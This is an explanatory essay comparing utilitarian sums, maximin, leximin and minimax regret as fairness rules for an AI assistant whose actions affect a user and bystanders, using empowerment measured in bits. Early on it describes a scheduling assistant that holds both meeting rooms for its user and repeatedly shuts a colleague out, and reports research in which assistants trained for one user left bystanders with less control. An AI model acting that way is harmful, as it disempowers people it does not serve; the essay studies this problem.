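# Fairness when one AI assistant affects several people: minimax regret versus the utilitarian sum

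## One assistant, several people: what is to be shared out and how it is measured

An AI assistant usually works for one person, but it often acts in places that other people also use, such as a home, a hospital ward or a shared calendar. Its actions for that person can expand or limit what the others are able to do. Fairness here concerns how the assistant should weigh people's gains and losses when it cannot give everyone their best achievable outcome.

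Suppose a manager's scheduling assistant can book the two meeting rooms in an office. The manager's plans change often, so the assistant books both rooms for most of the week and releases them late. The manager can now hold a meeting at almost any hour, even without notice. A colleague on the same floor tries to book a room for Tuesday morning, Tuesday afternoon and Wednesday, and is refused each time. Nobody told the assistant to shut the colleague out, but it kept the manager's options open by holding rooms the colleague could have used.

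The manager here is the user, the person the assistant exists to help. The colleague is a bystander, someone who shares the environment but whom the assistant is not there to help. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use both terms in *When Empowerment Disempowers*. They found that in small simulated worlds, assistants trained to serve a user often left a bystander with less control.

Here too, the assistant has to share out control. The rooms matter because a person who can choose whether to have one has more control over how their week goes. To compare ways of sharing control, we need a way to measure it.

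### Why designers turned to control

Assistants were usually designed to guess what a person wants and then help them get it. The guess can be wrong because people do not always act in line with their goals, and because the assistant may not consider the right goal. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed that the assistant stop guessing and instead increase the person's ability to affect their surroundings, whatever they then do with it.

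In the simplest test by Du and colleagues, a simulated person stands in the middle of a grid with a block on each side, too heavy for them to move. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see which square the person wants to reach. Given two candidate squares, one of them correct, an assistant that infers goals got the person there in all 100 trials. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the pair, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. In the failures, the assistant had put a block on the square the person was heading for. The person then stopped next to it, so the assistant could learn nothing more about the goal from their behaviour. An assistant that only tried to increase the person's control succeeded every time, though the person needed 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 with goal inference at its best. Goal inference is therefore still the better method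 when the goal is easy to guess. Du and colleagues also tested an approximation of the measure that is easier to compute with real users, who had to land a simulated spacecraft and succeeded more often with its help.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, extended the method to larger problems, including a cooperative cooking game in which the earlier stand-in did no better than an assistant acting at random. They also showed that if a person is equally likely to want any outcome, and can in principle reach every state, then over a long enough horizon more control raises a lower bound on that person's average reward. Those are strong assumptions, but the link between control and getting what one wants had previously been mostly an intuition. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the same objective to language models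 that help with programming, and reported that it beat every baseline at getting a simulated programmer to a correct solution on the first attempt.

All of this concerns an assistant and one person. Myers and colleagues raise the question of whom to empower but leave it to practitioners. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, observe that the work on empowerment does not account for aggregation across several humans, which the office needs.

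### Empowerment, in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, before it was used in assistants, as a motive for artificial agents that have no particular task and as a hypothesis about living ones. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it adds to the things they could do.

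Write A for the person's action, or for a sequence of actions, and S′ for the state that follows. The entropy of S′ is

H(S′) = −Σ p(s′) log₂ p(s′),

which gives the uncertainty about the later state in bits. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which action the person took. The difference between them is the mutual information:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

The difference is large when different actions reliably lead to different states. If the state changes at random whatever the person does, both entropies are high and the difference is zero, so variety alone does not count as control.

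Empowerment in a state s is the largest value this quantity can take:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where the maximum runs over all ways of distributing probability across the available actions. Information theorists call this the capacity of a channel, here the channel from what a person does to what happens next. The maximising distribution serves only for the calculation, and nobody has to behave that way.

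When every action has one certain outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach. A person on an open square who can step north, south, east or west can reach four squares, and log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a box blocks each side, all four moves leave the person in place, so there is one reachable state, and log₂ 1 = 0 bits. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives the general result that capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state. The colleague in the office, who tried three different times and met the same refusal at each, is in the same position.

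Because the scale is logarithmic, each extra bit doubles the number of reachable states. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map of a ten-by-ten maze in which empowerment over five moves ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst spot, or 11 reachable cells, to 5.52 bits in the best, or 46. Empowerment also depends on the number of moves considered. Over one move, a person shut in a tiny room with walls a step away has as much empowerment as a person in an open field, and the difference appears only over more moves. Figures for two people are therefore comparable, if at all, only over the same number of moves.

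Most work on assistants uses a relative of this quantity. Myers and colleagues call it effective empowerment: the same mutual information, computed for the way the person is assumed to act, without taking the maximum. They had a practical reason, since an assistant can observe what people do but has no samples of everything they might have done. Their full objective adds these terms up over time, with later ones discounted:

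E(π_H, π_R) = 𝔼[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ].

Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the assistant, aₜ is the human's action at time t, s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The sum rewards the assistant for leading the human towards states where they will have control later as well as now.

The two versions can give different values. On the open square with four free moves, empowerment is 2 bits. If the person steps north 70% of the time and in each other direction 10% of the time, their effective empowerment is about 1.36 bits. If they always step north, it is zero however open the square is, because an observer who learns the action learns nothing new. This result is odd, since the person may simply know where they are going.

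Yang and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the person picks actions uniformly at random. A person in the corner of a grid then has 1.5 bits of empowerment. Two of the four moves run into walls and leave the person in place, and the other two lead to new squares, so the three outcomes have probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter. The maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Yang and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on effective empowerment, but it is safer to treat it as a lower bound on the maximum, because a person with fixed habits can have an effective empowerment well below it.

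Both versions measure people's influence over what happens, not their success in reaching their goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that influence and success can differ widely.

### Level, change and regret

When an assistant affects two people, there is more than one way to measure how well the bystander is doing, and arguments about fairness go wrong when people confuse these measures.

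A person's level is simply the empowerment they have under a given policy of the assistant. Their change is that level minus the level they would have under a reference policy, some other behaviour of the assistant that serves as the point of comparison. Yang and colleagues used an assistant that acts at random; an assistant that does nothing is another natural choice. When the change is negative, the assistant has disempowered the person relative to that reference. Regret looks in the other direction. It starts from the person's ideal value, the most that they could get from any policy open to the assistant, and subtracts what they do get. In symbols, for person i and policy π:

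- level: Eᵢ(π)
- change: Eᵢ(π) − Eᵢ(π_ref)
- regret: Eᵢ* − Eᵢ(π), with Eᵢ* the largest Eᵢ over all available policies

An office example illustrates the differences, with a manager as the user and a colleague as the bystander. The numbers are invented and represent effective empowerment in bits, written as (user, bystander). With an idle assistant, the values are (2, 1.5), because old bookings that nobody needs fill the calendar and limit both people. The idle assistant is only the reference policy, not one of the options. An active assistant clears the old bookings and can then allocate the freed space in four ways. Policy 1 reserves nearly all of it for the manager, while Policies 3, 4 and 2, in that order, leave increasing amounts to the colleague. The ideal values are 6 for the manager, under Policy 1, and 3 for the colleague, under Policy 2.

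| Assistant's behaviour | Level | Change from idle | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle (reference only) | (2, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (4, 1.5) |
| Policy 1 | (6, 1) | (+4, −0.5) | (0, 2) |
| Policy 2 | (3, 3) | (+1, +1.5) | (3, 0) |
| Policy 3 | (5, 1.8) | (+3, +0.3) | (1, 1.2) |
| Policy 4 | (4, 2.3) | (+2, +0.8) | (2, 0.7) |

Expressed as counts of equally reachable states, the manager's level rises from 4 to 64 under Policy 1, and the colleague's falls from just under 3 to 2.

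Only Policy 1 disempowers anybody. It leaves the colleague half a bit worse off than the idle assistant would, but their regret is 2 bits because regret also counts the gain they would have had under another policy. Under Policy 3, the colleague is better off than with the idle assistant but still has a regret of 1.2 bits, so they could complain about regret but not about disempowerment.

Policy 4 gives the manager 4 bits and the colleague 2.3, so the colleague is worse off by level. But the manager is worse off by regret, because they fall 2 bits short of their ideal while the colleague falls 0.7 short. Anyone who wants to protect "the person who comes off worst" therefore has to say whether they mean by level or by regret.

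For a single person, the choice of column doesn't affect the ranking of policies, because change and regret always add up to the fixed distance from the reference value to the ideal value, which is 4 bits for the manager and 1.5 for the colleague. The same is true of totals across people. For Policies 1 to 4, the levels add up to 7, 6, 6.8 and 6.3, the changes to 3.5, 2.5, 3.3 and 2.8, and the regrets to 2, 3, 2.2 and 2.7, so Policy 1 has the best total in every column and Policy 2 the worst. The choice of column matters once a rule compares one person's figure with another's, as any rule that singles out the worst case must. The columns also depend on different facts. Replacing the idle assistant with a random one may change all the changes, but it leaves the levels and regrets under the four policies as they were. Adding a fifth policy that would give the colleague 5 bits raises the colleague's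 regret under the existing four by 2, even though the colleague's levels under those four stay the same.

### Four policies with no waste in them

Pareto optimality is economists' minimal test for any scheme of sharing. A policy passes if no available alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. A policy that fails wastes a chance to help someone without harming anyone else.

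All four policies pass. As the manager's level falls from 6 to 5, 4 and 3, the colleague's rises from 1 to 1.8, 2.3 and 3, so moving from any policy to any other helps one of them and hurts the other. The idle assistant would fail because Policies 2, 3 and 4 each give both people more than it does. Policy 1 does not, because it gives the colleague half a bit less than the idle assistant does.

The result holds only if the assistant must choose one of the four policies and cannot randomize between them, as the example assumes. If it could choose between Policies 2 and 3 with a fair coin, the two people would get (4, 2.4) on average, which matches Policy 4 for the manager and slightly exceeds it for the colleague.

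Sharing a space does not always produce a conflict of this kind. Salge and colleagues report work by Capdepuy on several agents in one environment, each trying to increase its own empowerment. In some settings one agent could gain only at another's expense, much as in a zero-sum game. In others, all the agents ended up with high empowerment even though each pursued only its own. The office falls between these cases, because three of the four policies improve on the idle assistant for both people, but how to divide the improvement is still in dispute.

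Pareto optimality cannot settle that, as it has no objection to any of the four. The choice needs a further rule, and the main candidates disagree about this very table:

- The utilitarian sum picks the policy with the largest total across persons, here Policy 1 with 7 bits. Joint empowerment, a training objective that adds the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weight, puts this rule into practice.
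- Maximin picks the policy whose worst-off person has most, here Policy 2, where both have 3 bits. Leximin does the same and breaks ties by the next worst-off, and so on.
- Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret, taken over persons, is smallest, here Policy 3 with 1.2 bits.
- A rule based on relative improvement looks at the share of the distance between a person's reference value and ideal value that a policy delivers, and makes the smallest share as large as it can. Here that is Policy 4, with 50% for the manager and 53% for the colleague.
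- An inequality-averse aggregate, such as the one Heitzig and Potham propose for their own measure of power, counts everyone but gives more weight to a bit in the hands of someone who has few; its choice depends on how steeply the weights fall.

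## The case for the largest total

The utilitarian sum counts a bit of control equally, whoever has it, so it picks Policy 1 in the office, with a total of 7 bits, even though the colleague has less control than with the idle assistant. Yang and colleagues tested this rule in simulation under the name "joint empowerment".

For a long time, utilitarians offered little reason for adding up people's welfare beyond convenience, which is a poor reason for leaving someone worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding in the 1950s.

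### From gambles to a sum

Harsanyi's argument starts from how people choose under risk. A person satisfies expected utility theory if we can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher probability-weighted average utility. We get these numbers from the person's own choices. We assign 0 to their worst outcome and 1 to their best. If they are indifferent between an outcome in between and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome has utility 0.7.

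Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, applied this to groups. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present, the theorem has these premises:

- Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies expected utility theory.
- So does the ranking of a social observer, meaning anyone who judges the same gambles from a moral point of view.
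- The observer respects unanimity. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the observer agrees, and if someone also finds it strictly better, so does the observer.

It follows that the observer must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the individual utilities,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

with positive weights.

The core of the proof is short. Take the manager and the colleague, and suppose each could get either a good outcome, with utility u for the manager and v for the colleague, or their worst outcome, with utility 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In the shared gamble, heads gives both of them their good outcomes and tails gives both their worst. In the split gamble, heads gives the manager the good outcome and the colleague the worst, and tails does the reverse. Either way, each person has a 50% chance of their own good outcome, so each is indifferent between the gambles.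 By unanimity the observer must be indifferent too:

½W(u, v) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(u, 0) + ½W(0, v).

If we set W(0, 0) to zero, this gives W(u, v) = W(u, 0) + W(0, v). When the colleague's outcome stays the same, only the manager's preferences count, so W(u, 0) is the manager's utility times some constant. The same holds for the colleague, so W is a weighted sum of their utilities.

An egalitarian will want to object when the observer declares the two gambles equally good, because the split gamble always leaves one person lucky and the other not, and the shared gamble never does. But neither the manager nor the colleague prefers the shared gamble, so the egalitarian has to call it better even though it is better for nobody. I think this is the utilitarian's best argument, but it does not refute the egalitarian. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept unanimity for outcomes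 that are certain but reject it for gambles.

Harsanyi's theorem has held up well. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), his original proof contained a mistake, but later authors found various other proofs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that Harsanyi relied on an assumption he made explicit only in 1992, that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for another. The office case violates this assumption because no policy gives both people their ideal values. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that moral theory may consider merely possible cases, and that the theorem holds without the assumption, although the weights may then no longer be unique. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of unanimity still leave a ranking close to a weighted sum.

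### Why the weights should be equal

The aggregation theorem does not determine how large the weights are. A rule that counts the manager's utility a hundred times as heavily as the colleague's satisfies every premise.

Harsanyi used a different argument for equal weights. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being put in the place of each person affected, and who would take on that person's tastes and attitudes along with their circumstances. A rational observer would maximise expected utility, which here is the average of the manager's and the colleague's utilities. For a fixed group, ranking by the average is the same as ranking by the sum.

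With bits in place of utility, the observer expects 3.5 bits under Policy 1, 3.4 under Policy 3, 3.15 under Policy 4 and 3 under Policy 2. Two employees in a real office could be in a similar position if they swapped roles every week, so that each was the assistant's user half the time. Each would average 3.5 bits under Policy 1 and 3 under Policy 2, so both have a reason to vote for Policy 1, including this week's bystander.

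That calculation assumes that the observer values every bit equally, an assumption that the economist Amartya Sen's objection to Harsanyi calls into question. The utilities in the theorem represent how people rank gambles, and they need not be proportional to how well off people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Someone with that utility function is averse to risk and would prefer a moderate amount for certain to an even chance of twice that amount or nothing. Adding up the square roots gives extra weight to gains for people who have little, so the resulting rule is no longer utilitarian about well-being. An observer who valued bits this way would choose Policy 3 and rank Policy 1 last.

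Harsanyi thus showed that anyone who accepts his premises must be exactly as averse to inequality between people as they think one person should be to risk. To justify the plain sum, they must also argue for risk neutrality.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi against Sen. She argues that "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity, at least before decision theory existed, so critics cannot accuse Harsanyi of measuring the wrong one. In her view, utility derived from gambles is a reasonable way to make the vague idea precise.

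### What carries over to bits

Greaves's defence does not work for empowerment, which is measured in bits. The scale of bits comes from information theory and does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk, so people may well not value control in proportion to bits. For example, 3 bits for certain and an even chance of 0 or 6 bits have the same expected value, but the first gives 8 options and the second gives either 1 or 64. Many people would clearly prefer one of these to the other, though they would not all prefer the same one.

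So the premise about individual rankings fails if we treat bits as utilities. People's preferences may well satisfy expected utility theory, but the theorem then implies that we should add their utilities, and it doesn't determine how those utilities depend on bits.

The unanimity premise fails too. Suppose the manager and the colleague would both gladly give up their flexibility for a guaranteed weekly slot each at a fixed time. They would have fewer bits but be happier. An assistant that maximises the sum of bits would refuse them this arrangement. One could restate the premise in terms of unanimous gains in control, but then it would no longer express respect for people's own judgement. Harsanyi saw a version of this problem. He allowed readers to replace actual preferences with the ones people ought to have, but warned that his postulates would then lose most of their individualistic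 meaning.

Another difficulty is mathematical, because a gamble's utility in Harsanyi's sense is by definition the average utility of its possible outcomes, but empowerment does not average this way. Suppose a person has two buttons that open two rooms, and the assistant tosses a coin to decide which button opens which. Either arrangement gives the person 1 bit of control over which room they enter. But if they never learn how the coin fell, each button is equally likely to open either room, so they have 0 bits. Averaging empowerment over a gamble is valid only when people learn the result before they act.

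The premise about the observer does carry over, since a designer can rank policies in line with expected utility theory whatever the quantity. So does a principle called separability, which Marcus Fleming used in 1952 to derive a sum without any appeal to risk. Separability requires that if two policies differ only in their effects on the manager and the colleague, the ranking should not depend on how much control a visitor down the hall has. Given at least three people and some technical conditions, the ranking must then take the form

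f₁(E₁) + f₂(E₂) + f₃(E₃) + …,

where each f turns one person's bits into moral value. This is a decent argument for adding something up across people. But the functions may be curved, so it isn't yet an argument for adding bits. For that, a designer has to claim that an extra bit is worth about the same to anyone at any level. The lower bound on reward that Myers and colleagues proved gives this claim only partial support.

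### Adding bits means multiplying options

The sum of bits is less harsh on people with few options than it looks. Two to the power of a person's bits gives their effective number of options, and adding exponents means multiplying:

2^(E₁ + E₂) = 2^E₁ × 2^E₂.

So the policy with the most bits in total is the one with the largest product of options.

| Policy | Options (manager, colleague) | Product of options | Sum of options |
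| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64 and 2 | 128 | 66 |
| 2 | 8 and 8 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 32 and 3.5 | 111 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 16 and 4.9 | 79 | 20.9 |

When options are multiplied, doubling one person's options exactly makes up for halving another's. Taking the colleague from 2 options to 4 counts as much as taking the manager from 32 to 64, though the colleague gains 2 options and the manager gains 32. Splitting 34 options into 32 and 2 gives 6 bits in total, while 17 each gives about 8.2. Adding the options directly gives 34 for both splits. Policy 1 wins in the office under either method, but its lead over Policy 2 is a factor of four when options are multiplied and a factor of two when they are added.

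This built-in aversion to inequality is limited, however. A person with a single option has 0 bits, so taking away someone's last real choice, from 2 options to 1, lowers the total by only 1 bit. The manager can offset that loss by going from 64 options to 128. The rule also counts every bit equally, no matter who has it, so it would rank a policy that gave both people 3.5 bits level with Policy 1.

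### A policy that no weight selects

A designer who finds equal weights too hard on the bystander might count the colleague's bits more heavily. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem permits this. With weight 1 on the manager and weight w on the colleague, the scores are:

| Policy | Score | w = 1 | w = 1.5 | w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 + w | **7** | 7.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 + 3w | 6 | 7.5 | **9** |
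| 3 | 5 + 1.8w | 6.8 | **7.7** | 8.6 |
| 4 | 4 + 2.3w | 6.3 | 7.45 | 8.6 |

Policy 1 wins when the weight w is below 1.25, Policy 3 wins between 1.25 and about 1.67, and Policy 2 wins above that. Policy 4 never wins, because it beats Policy 3 only when w is above 2 and beats Policy 2 only when w is below about 1.43.

On a graph with the manager's bits on one axis and the colleague's on the other, Policy 4 is at (4, 2.3), just below the straight line from Policy 2 to Policy 3, which passes through (4, 2.4). A weighted sum can only pick points on the outer edge of the shape that such lines enclose, so no weights will select Policy 4. Policy 4 is still Pareto optimal and looks like a sensible compromise, but someone who thinks it is the fairest of the four cannot express that view by adjusting the weights.

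A utilitarian can reply that Policy 4 should not be chosen, because an even lottery between Policies 2 and 3 averages (4, 2.4). If the numbers were utilities, choosing Policy 4 over that lottery would violate unanimity.

This is a good reply when lotteries are available, but the office example doesn't allow them. With bits, it also requires that both people see how the coin fell before they plan their week. The lottery always ends with either (3, 3) or (5, 1.8), never the compromise itself, so an objector who cares about how people actually end up loses nothing by preferring Policy 4. This is the same disagreement as the one over the shared and split gambles.

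### People who gain by exaggerating

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows everyone's preferences. In practice, an assistant that adds up preferences has to find out what they are, and people may have reason to mislead it.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) is an early formal treatment of one robot serving several people. In an ordinary assistance game, one person knows what they want, the robot does not, and both do best if the robot learns it. In the multi-principal version, the robot watches each person perform a task, infers what each values, and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. The people no longer share the robot's goal, because each cares about their own payoff rather than the total.

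Many learning methods match the average of the behaviour they observe, which makes exaggeration easy. Suppose the manager wants the assistant to hold rooms for 6 hours a day and the colleague wants 2. If both behave honestly, the assistant settles on 4. If the manager instead acts like someone who wants 10 hours, the average is 6, which is what the manager wanted. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a person can compute the best such distortion quickly even in more complicated settings, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent people from exaggerating.

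A better learning method won't remove the problem in general. Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that a collective procedure in which everyone always has a best strategy, whatever the others do, must be a random mixture of two unattractive kinds of procedure, those with only two possible outcomes and those in which a single person decides.

Fickinger and colleagues propose getting round this problem by having the robot learn from behaviour that matters to people in its own right. If the manager has to live with the rooms they book during the learning period, pretending to need 10 hours has a direct downside for them. Let β be the weight a person puts on the direct results of their own behaviour, compared with what the robot does later. When payoffs are whole numbers no larger than M, honesty is the best strategy under every procedure once β exceeds M. Smaller values of β also help. In a vote among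 three people over three alternatives, the share of possible preferences that give a voter reason to be strategic falls from a third to a ninth as β goes from 0 to 1.

If M is 10, the full guarantee requires people to care more than ten times as much about their own work as about the robot's contribution, and a robot that matters so little to them would be of little use. Fickinger and colleagues simulated a small grid world, where the strategic person became honest only when β was above 100. They describe the general problem as open.

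Honest behaviour may still reveal too little about people's preferences. Suppose one person values three actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the largest total, 0.8, but it is nobody's favourite, so a robot that only watches each person act alone would never see it chosen. Fickinger and colleagues therefore also analysed a robot that works with people in turn and stops rewarding choices they have already made, which pushes them to reveal their second and third preferences.

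An assistant that adds up empowerment avoids part of this problem because it doesn't ask what anyone wants. It can work out the manager's control from the calendar and the booking rules. Effective empowerment brings back some of the problem, since it depends on how a person is seen to act. Someone who varied their bookings for show could appear to make more use of their freedom, and so be given more of it. Yang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that everyone acts at random, but that assumption ignores how people really behave.

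### Sacrifice and the utility monster

The best-known objection to the sum is that it allows any loss to one person, however large, if another person gains more. Robert Nozick illustrated this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the utility monster, a being that gets far more utility out of any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Maximising the total would mean giving everything to the monster.

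The logarithm in empowerment only sometimes keeps such monsters small. Each extra bit requires doubling the number of options, but options often combine. A person who controls ten independent yes-or-no switches can choose among 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits, and each further switch adds one bit however many they already have. If bookings work like switches, the sum is the same whoever holds them, so a small advantage in what the manager can do with each booking would be enough to send all of them to the manager.

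Utilitarians can point out that the sum protects bystanders better when there are more of them. Suppose a second colleague joins the office and gets the same number of bits as the first under each policy. Policy 1 now totals 8, Policies 3 and 4 both total 8.6, and Policy 2 has the largest total, 9. Adding the second colleague has the same effect as giving the first a weight of 2. The rule leaves a lone bystander badly exposed but not a crowd of them, which a utilitarian will say is right because more people stand to lose.

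They can also count the total over months. A colleague who keeps finding the rooms full will start making defensive bookings, and the calendar will clog up again for everybody, so Policy 1 may no longer have the largest total. This is often true, and it is a good reason to measure control over long periods. But the colleague's protection then depends on their ability to cause trouble, so this argument doesn't protect a bystander who can't retaliate.

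Harsanyi's impartial observer argument is a more principled answer. Someone with an equal chance of being the monster or one of its victims would accept the arrangement because it offers higher expected utility, so it is not biased in the monster's favour. John Rawls thought this kind of reasoning misses what is wrong. *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark) summarises his charge as being that utilitarianism fails to treat individuals as ends in themselves and not merely as means to the social good. If the two employees in the office swapped roles each week, the colleague would get back what they gave up. When the manager is always the user, the colleague's equal chance is only hypothetical, and they never recover what they lose.

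Rawls's remedy was to give priority to whoever has least. Harsanyi replied in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality* (1975) that this would discriminate against the legitimate needs of everyone who enjoys any good fortune.

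## The case for whoever has least

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asks a question close to Harsanyi's: what would people choose if they did not know their place in society? In what he calls the original position, people have to agree on principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They do not know their class, their talents or even what they want out of life, so none can tailor the principles to suit themselves. Each cares only about their own prospects and feels no envy.

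These people begin with equal shares, since nobody has grounds to expect more or reason to accept less. But if higher rewards for entrepreneurs raise production, and some of the proceeds reach unskilled workers, those workers would lose by insisting on equality. So the parties allow inequalities that improve the prospects of the group that has least. Rawls calls this the difference principle, and he ranks it below equal basic liberties and fair access to offices and positions.

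On this view, an inequality is excessive if reducing it would help the worst-off. Policy 3 in the office fails this test because the colleague would gain control if the assistant left the manager with less, even though both people have more control than they do with the idle assistant. Policies 1 and 4 fail in the same way, and only Policy 2 passes.

The shares consist of what Rawls calls primary goods, such as liberty, opportunity and income, which are useful to people whatever their aims. Rawls could not measure the shares in utility, because people who don't know their aims can't estimate it. Designers of assistants had a similar reason for turning from goals to control, so empowerment fits Rawls's theory more easily than Harsanyi's.

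### Guarding against the worst place

Rawls compares the choice in the original position to a rule from decision theory, also called maximin: judge each option by its worst possible outcome, and take the option whose worst outcome is best. He illustrates it with these gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars:

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
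| 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects Decision 3, which guarantees at least $500. If the circumstances are equally likely, Decision 3 also has the highest average, about $633 compared with $433 for each of the others. So the table illustrates maximin but gives no reason to prefer it to Harsanyi's averaging.

Rawls thinks maximin makes sense in special cases, when the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about anything above the guaranteed minimum, and could end up with something intolerable under the other options. He argues that the original position has all three features to a high degree, because the veil hides the probabilities, his principles secure a satisfactory minimum, and a utilitarian society might permit serious violations of liberty.

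The office example fits these conditions poorly. Someone who knows only that they will be either the manager or the colleague can reasonably give each a probability of one half. They may well care about having 6 bits instead of 3, and having only 1 bit of control over meeting rooms is inconvenient but not catastrophic. Rawls's argument would fit much better in a hospital ward if an assistant serving the staff left a patient unable to call anyone, because more flexibility for the staff might not make up for that.

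Harsanyi argued that no one can avoid using probabilities. If you would rather get $100 if a candidate wins than $100 if the candidate loses, you show that you think the candidate's chance of winning is at least even. Likewise, people who follow maximin act as if they were almost certain to end up in the worst position, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that.

Ignorance of the probabilities does not lead to maximin in particular, either. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four criteria for choosing without known probabilities, including treating all possibilities as equally likely, maximin, and minimax regret. Behind a veil in the office, equal likelihood would lead to Policy 1, maximin to Policy 2, and minimax regret to Policy 3.

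Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls his principle and the rule for gamblers "two very different things" and sets out to defend the principle without the rule. He had already given one such defence in his 1971 book, arguing that a society depends on everyone's cooperation and so needs terms that even those who do worst can willingly accept. Under Policy 1, the manager can tell the colleague only that the total is larger, whereas the designer of an assistant that follows Policy 2 can tell both of them that every alternative would leave somebody with less than either has now.

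Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, also concludes that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals, not about a technical point in decision theory. Rawls's model represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents impersonality. If this is right, showing that maximin is a bad rule for gambling does not refute it as a rule for sharing.

### Maximin and leximin

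For an assistant, maximin means choosing the policy π that maximises

minᵢ Eᵢ(π),

the level of whoever has least. In the office this is Policy 2, where the lower value is 3. Counting options instead of bits gives the same answer. Any rescaling that treats everyone alike and keeps larger values larger leaves the choice unchanged. The sum has no such stability, as replacing bits with their square roots moved its choice from Policy 1 to Policy 3. Even Harsanyi thought this a real advantage in practical work, such as studies of income tax.

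But maximin can allow waste. Suppose another policy gave the manager 4 bits and the colleague 3. The lower value would be 3, the same as under Policy 2, so maximin would rank the two policies equally. An assistant using maximin could then pick Policy 2, even though it is worse for the manager and no better for the colleague.

Leximin removes this defect. Sort the levels under each policy from lowest to highest and write them as E₍₁₎ ≤ E₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ E₍ₙ₎. As *Robust and fair work allocation* (2022) defines it, one policy is leximin-greater than another if there is a position k such that

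- the two sorted lists agree at every position before k, and
- the first policy has the higher value at position k.

Here (3, 4) beats (3, 3) at the second position. Rawls called the same idea the "lexical difference principle", but he usually used the simpler version because he assumed that any change for those at the top also affects those at the bottom.

With more people, leximin does more than prevent waste. If a visitor with 1 bit of control under every policy joins the office, the lowest value is always 1, so maximin permits all four policies. Leximin then compares the second-lowest values, which are 1, 3, 1.8 and 2.3, and selects Policy 2 again.

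### Computing the policy

An assistant makes many decisions in sequence, and it can't tell who will end up worst off by looking at one decision alone. Giving the colleague a room today may be pointless if they will have plenty by Friday. Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, worked out how to plan for this when each person collects rewards over time. Write ψᵢ(π) for person i's total discounted reward under policy π. Their planner maximises

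minᵢ ψᵢ(π) + (ε/n) Σᵢ ψᵢ(π),

where n is the number of people and ε is a tiny positive number.

The small second term ensures that a policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody scores higher, because its minimum is at least as high and its total is higher. The rule differs from leximin because it uses the total to break ties. In the office with the visitor, where the minimum is always 1, it would select Policy 1, with a total of 8 bits, and leave the colleague at the bottom.

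Zhang and Shah's first method is a linear programme, a type of problem for which fast standard solvers exist. Let f(x, a) be how often the system is in state x and takes action a, with later visits discounted. Each person's total is then a linear expression,

ψᵢ = Σ f(x, a) Rᵢ(x, a),

where Rᵢ is person i's reward. One set of constraints keeps the frequencies consistent: visits to a state must equal its probability at the start plus the discounted flow into it. The minimum is not linear, so Zhang and Shah add a variable z, require z ≤ ψᵢ for every person, and maximise z together with the small term. The solver raises z until it meets the lowest total. Dividing f(x, a) by the sum of f over all actions in state x gives the probability of taking action a there.

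Their second method turns the problem into a zero-sum game. The planner picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent tries to keep the score low by choosing whose total counts. Both may randomise. The opponent's probabilities act as weights on people, so the planner does best by maximising a weighted sum of their totals, which is an ordinary planning problem.

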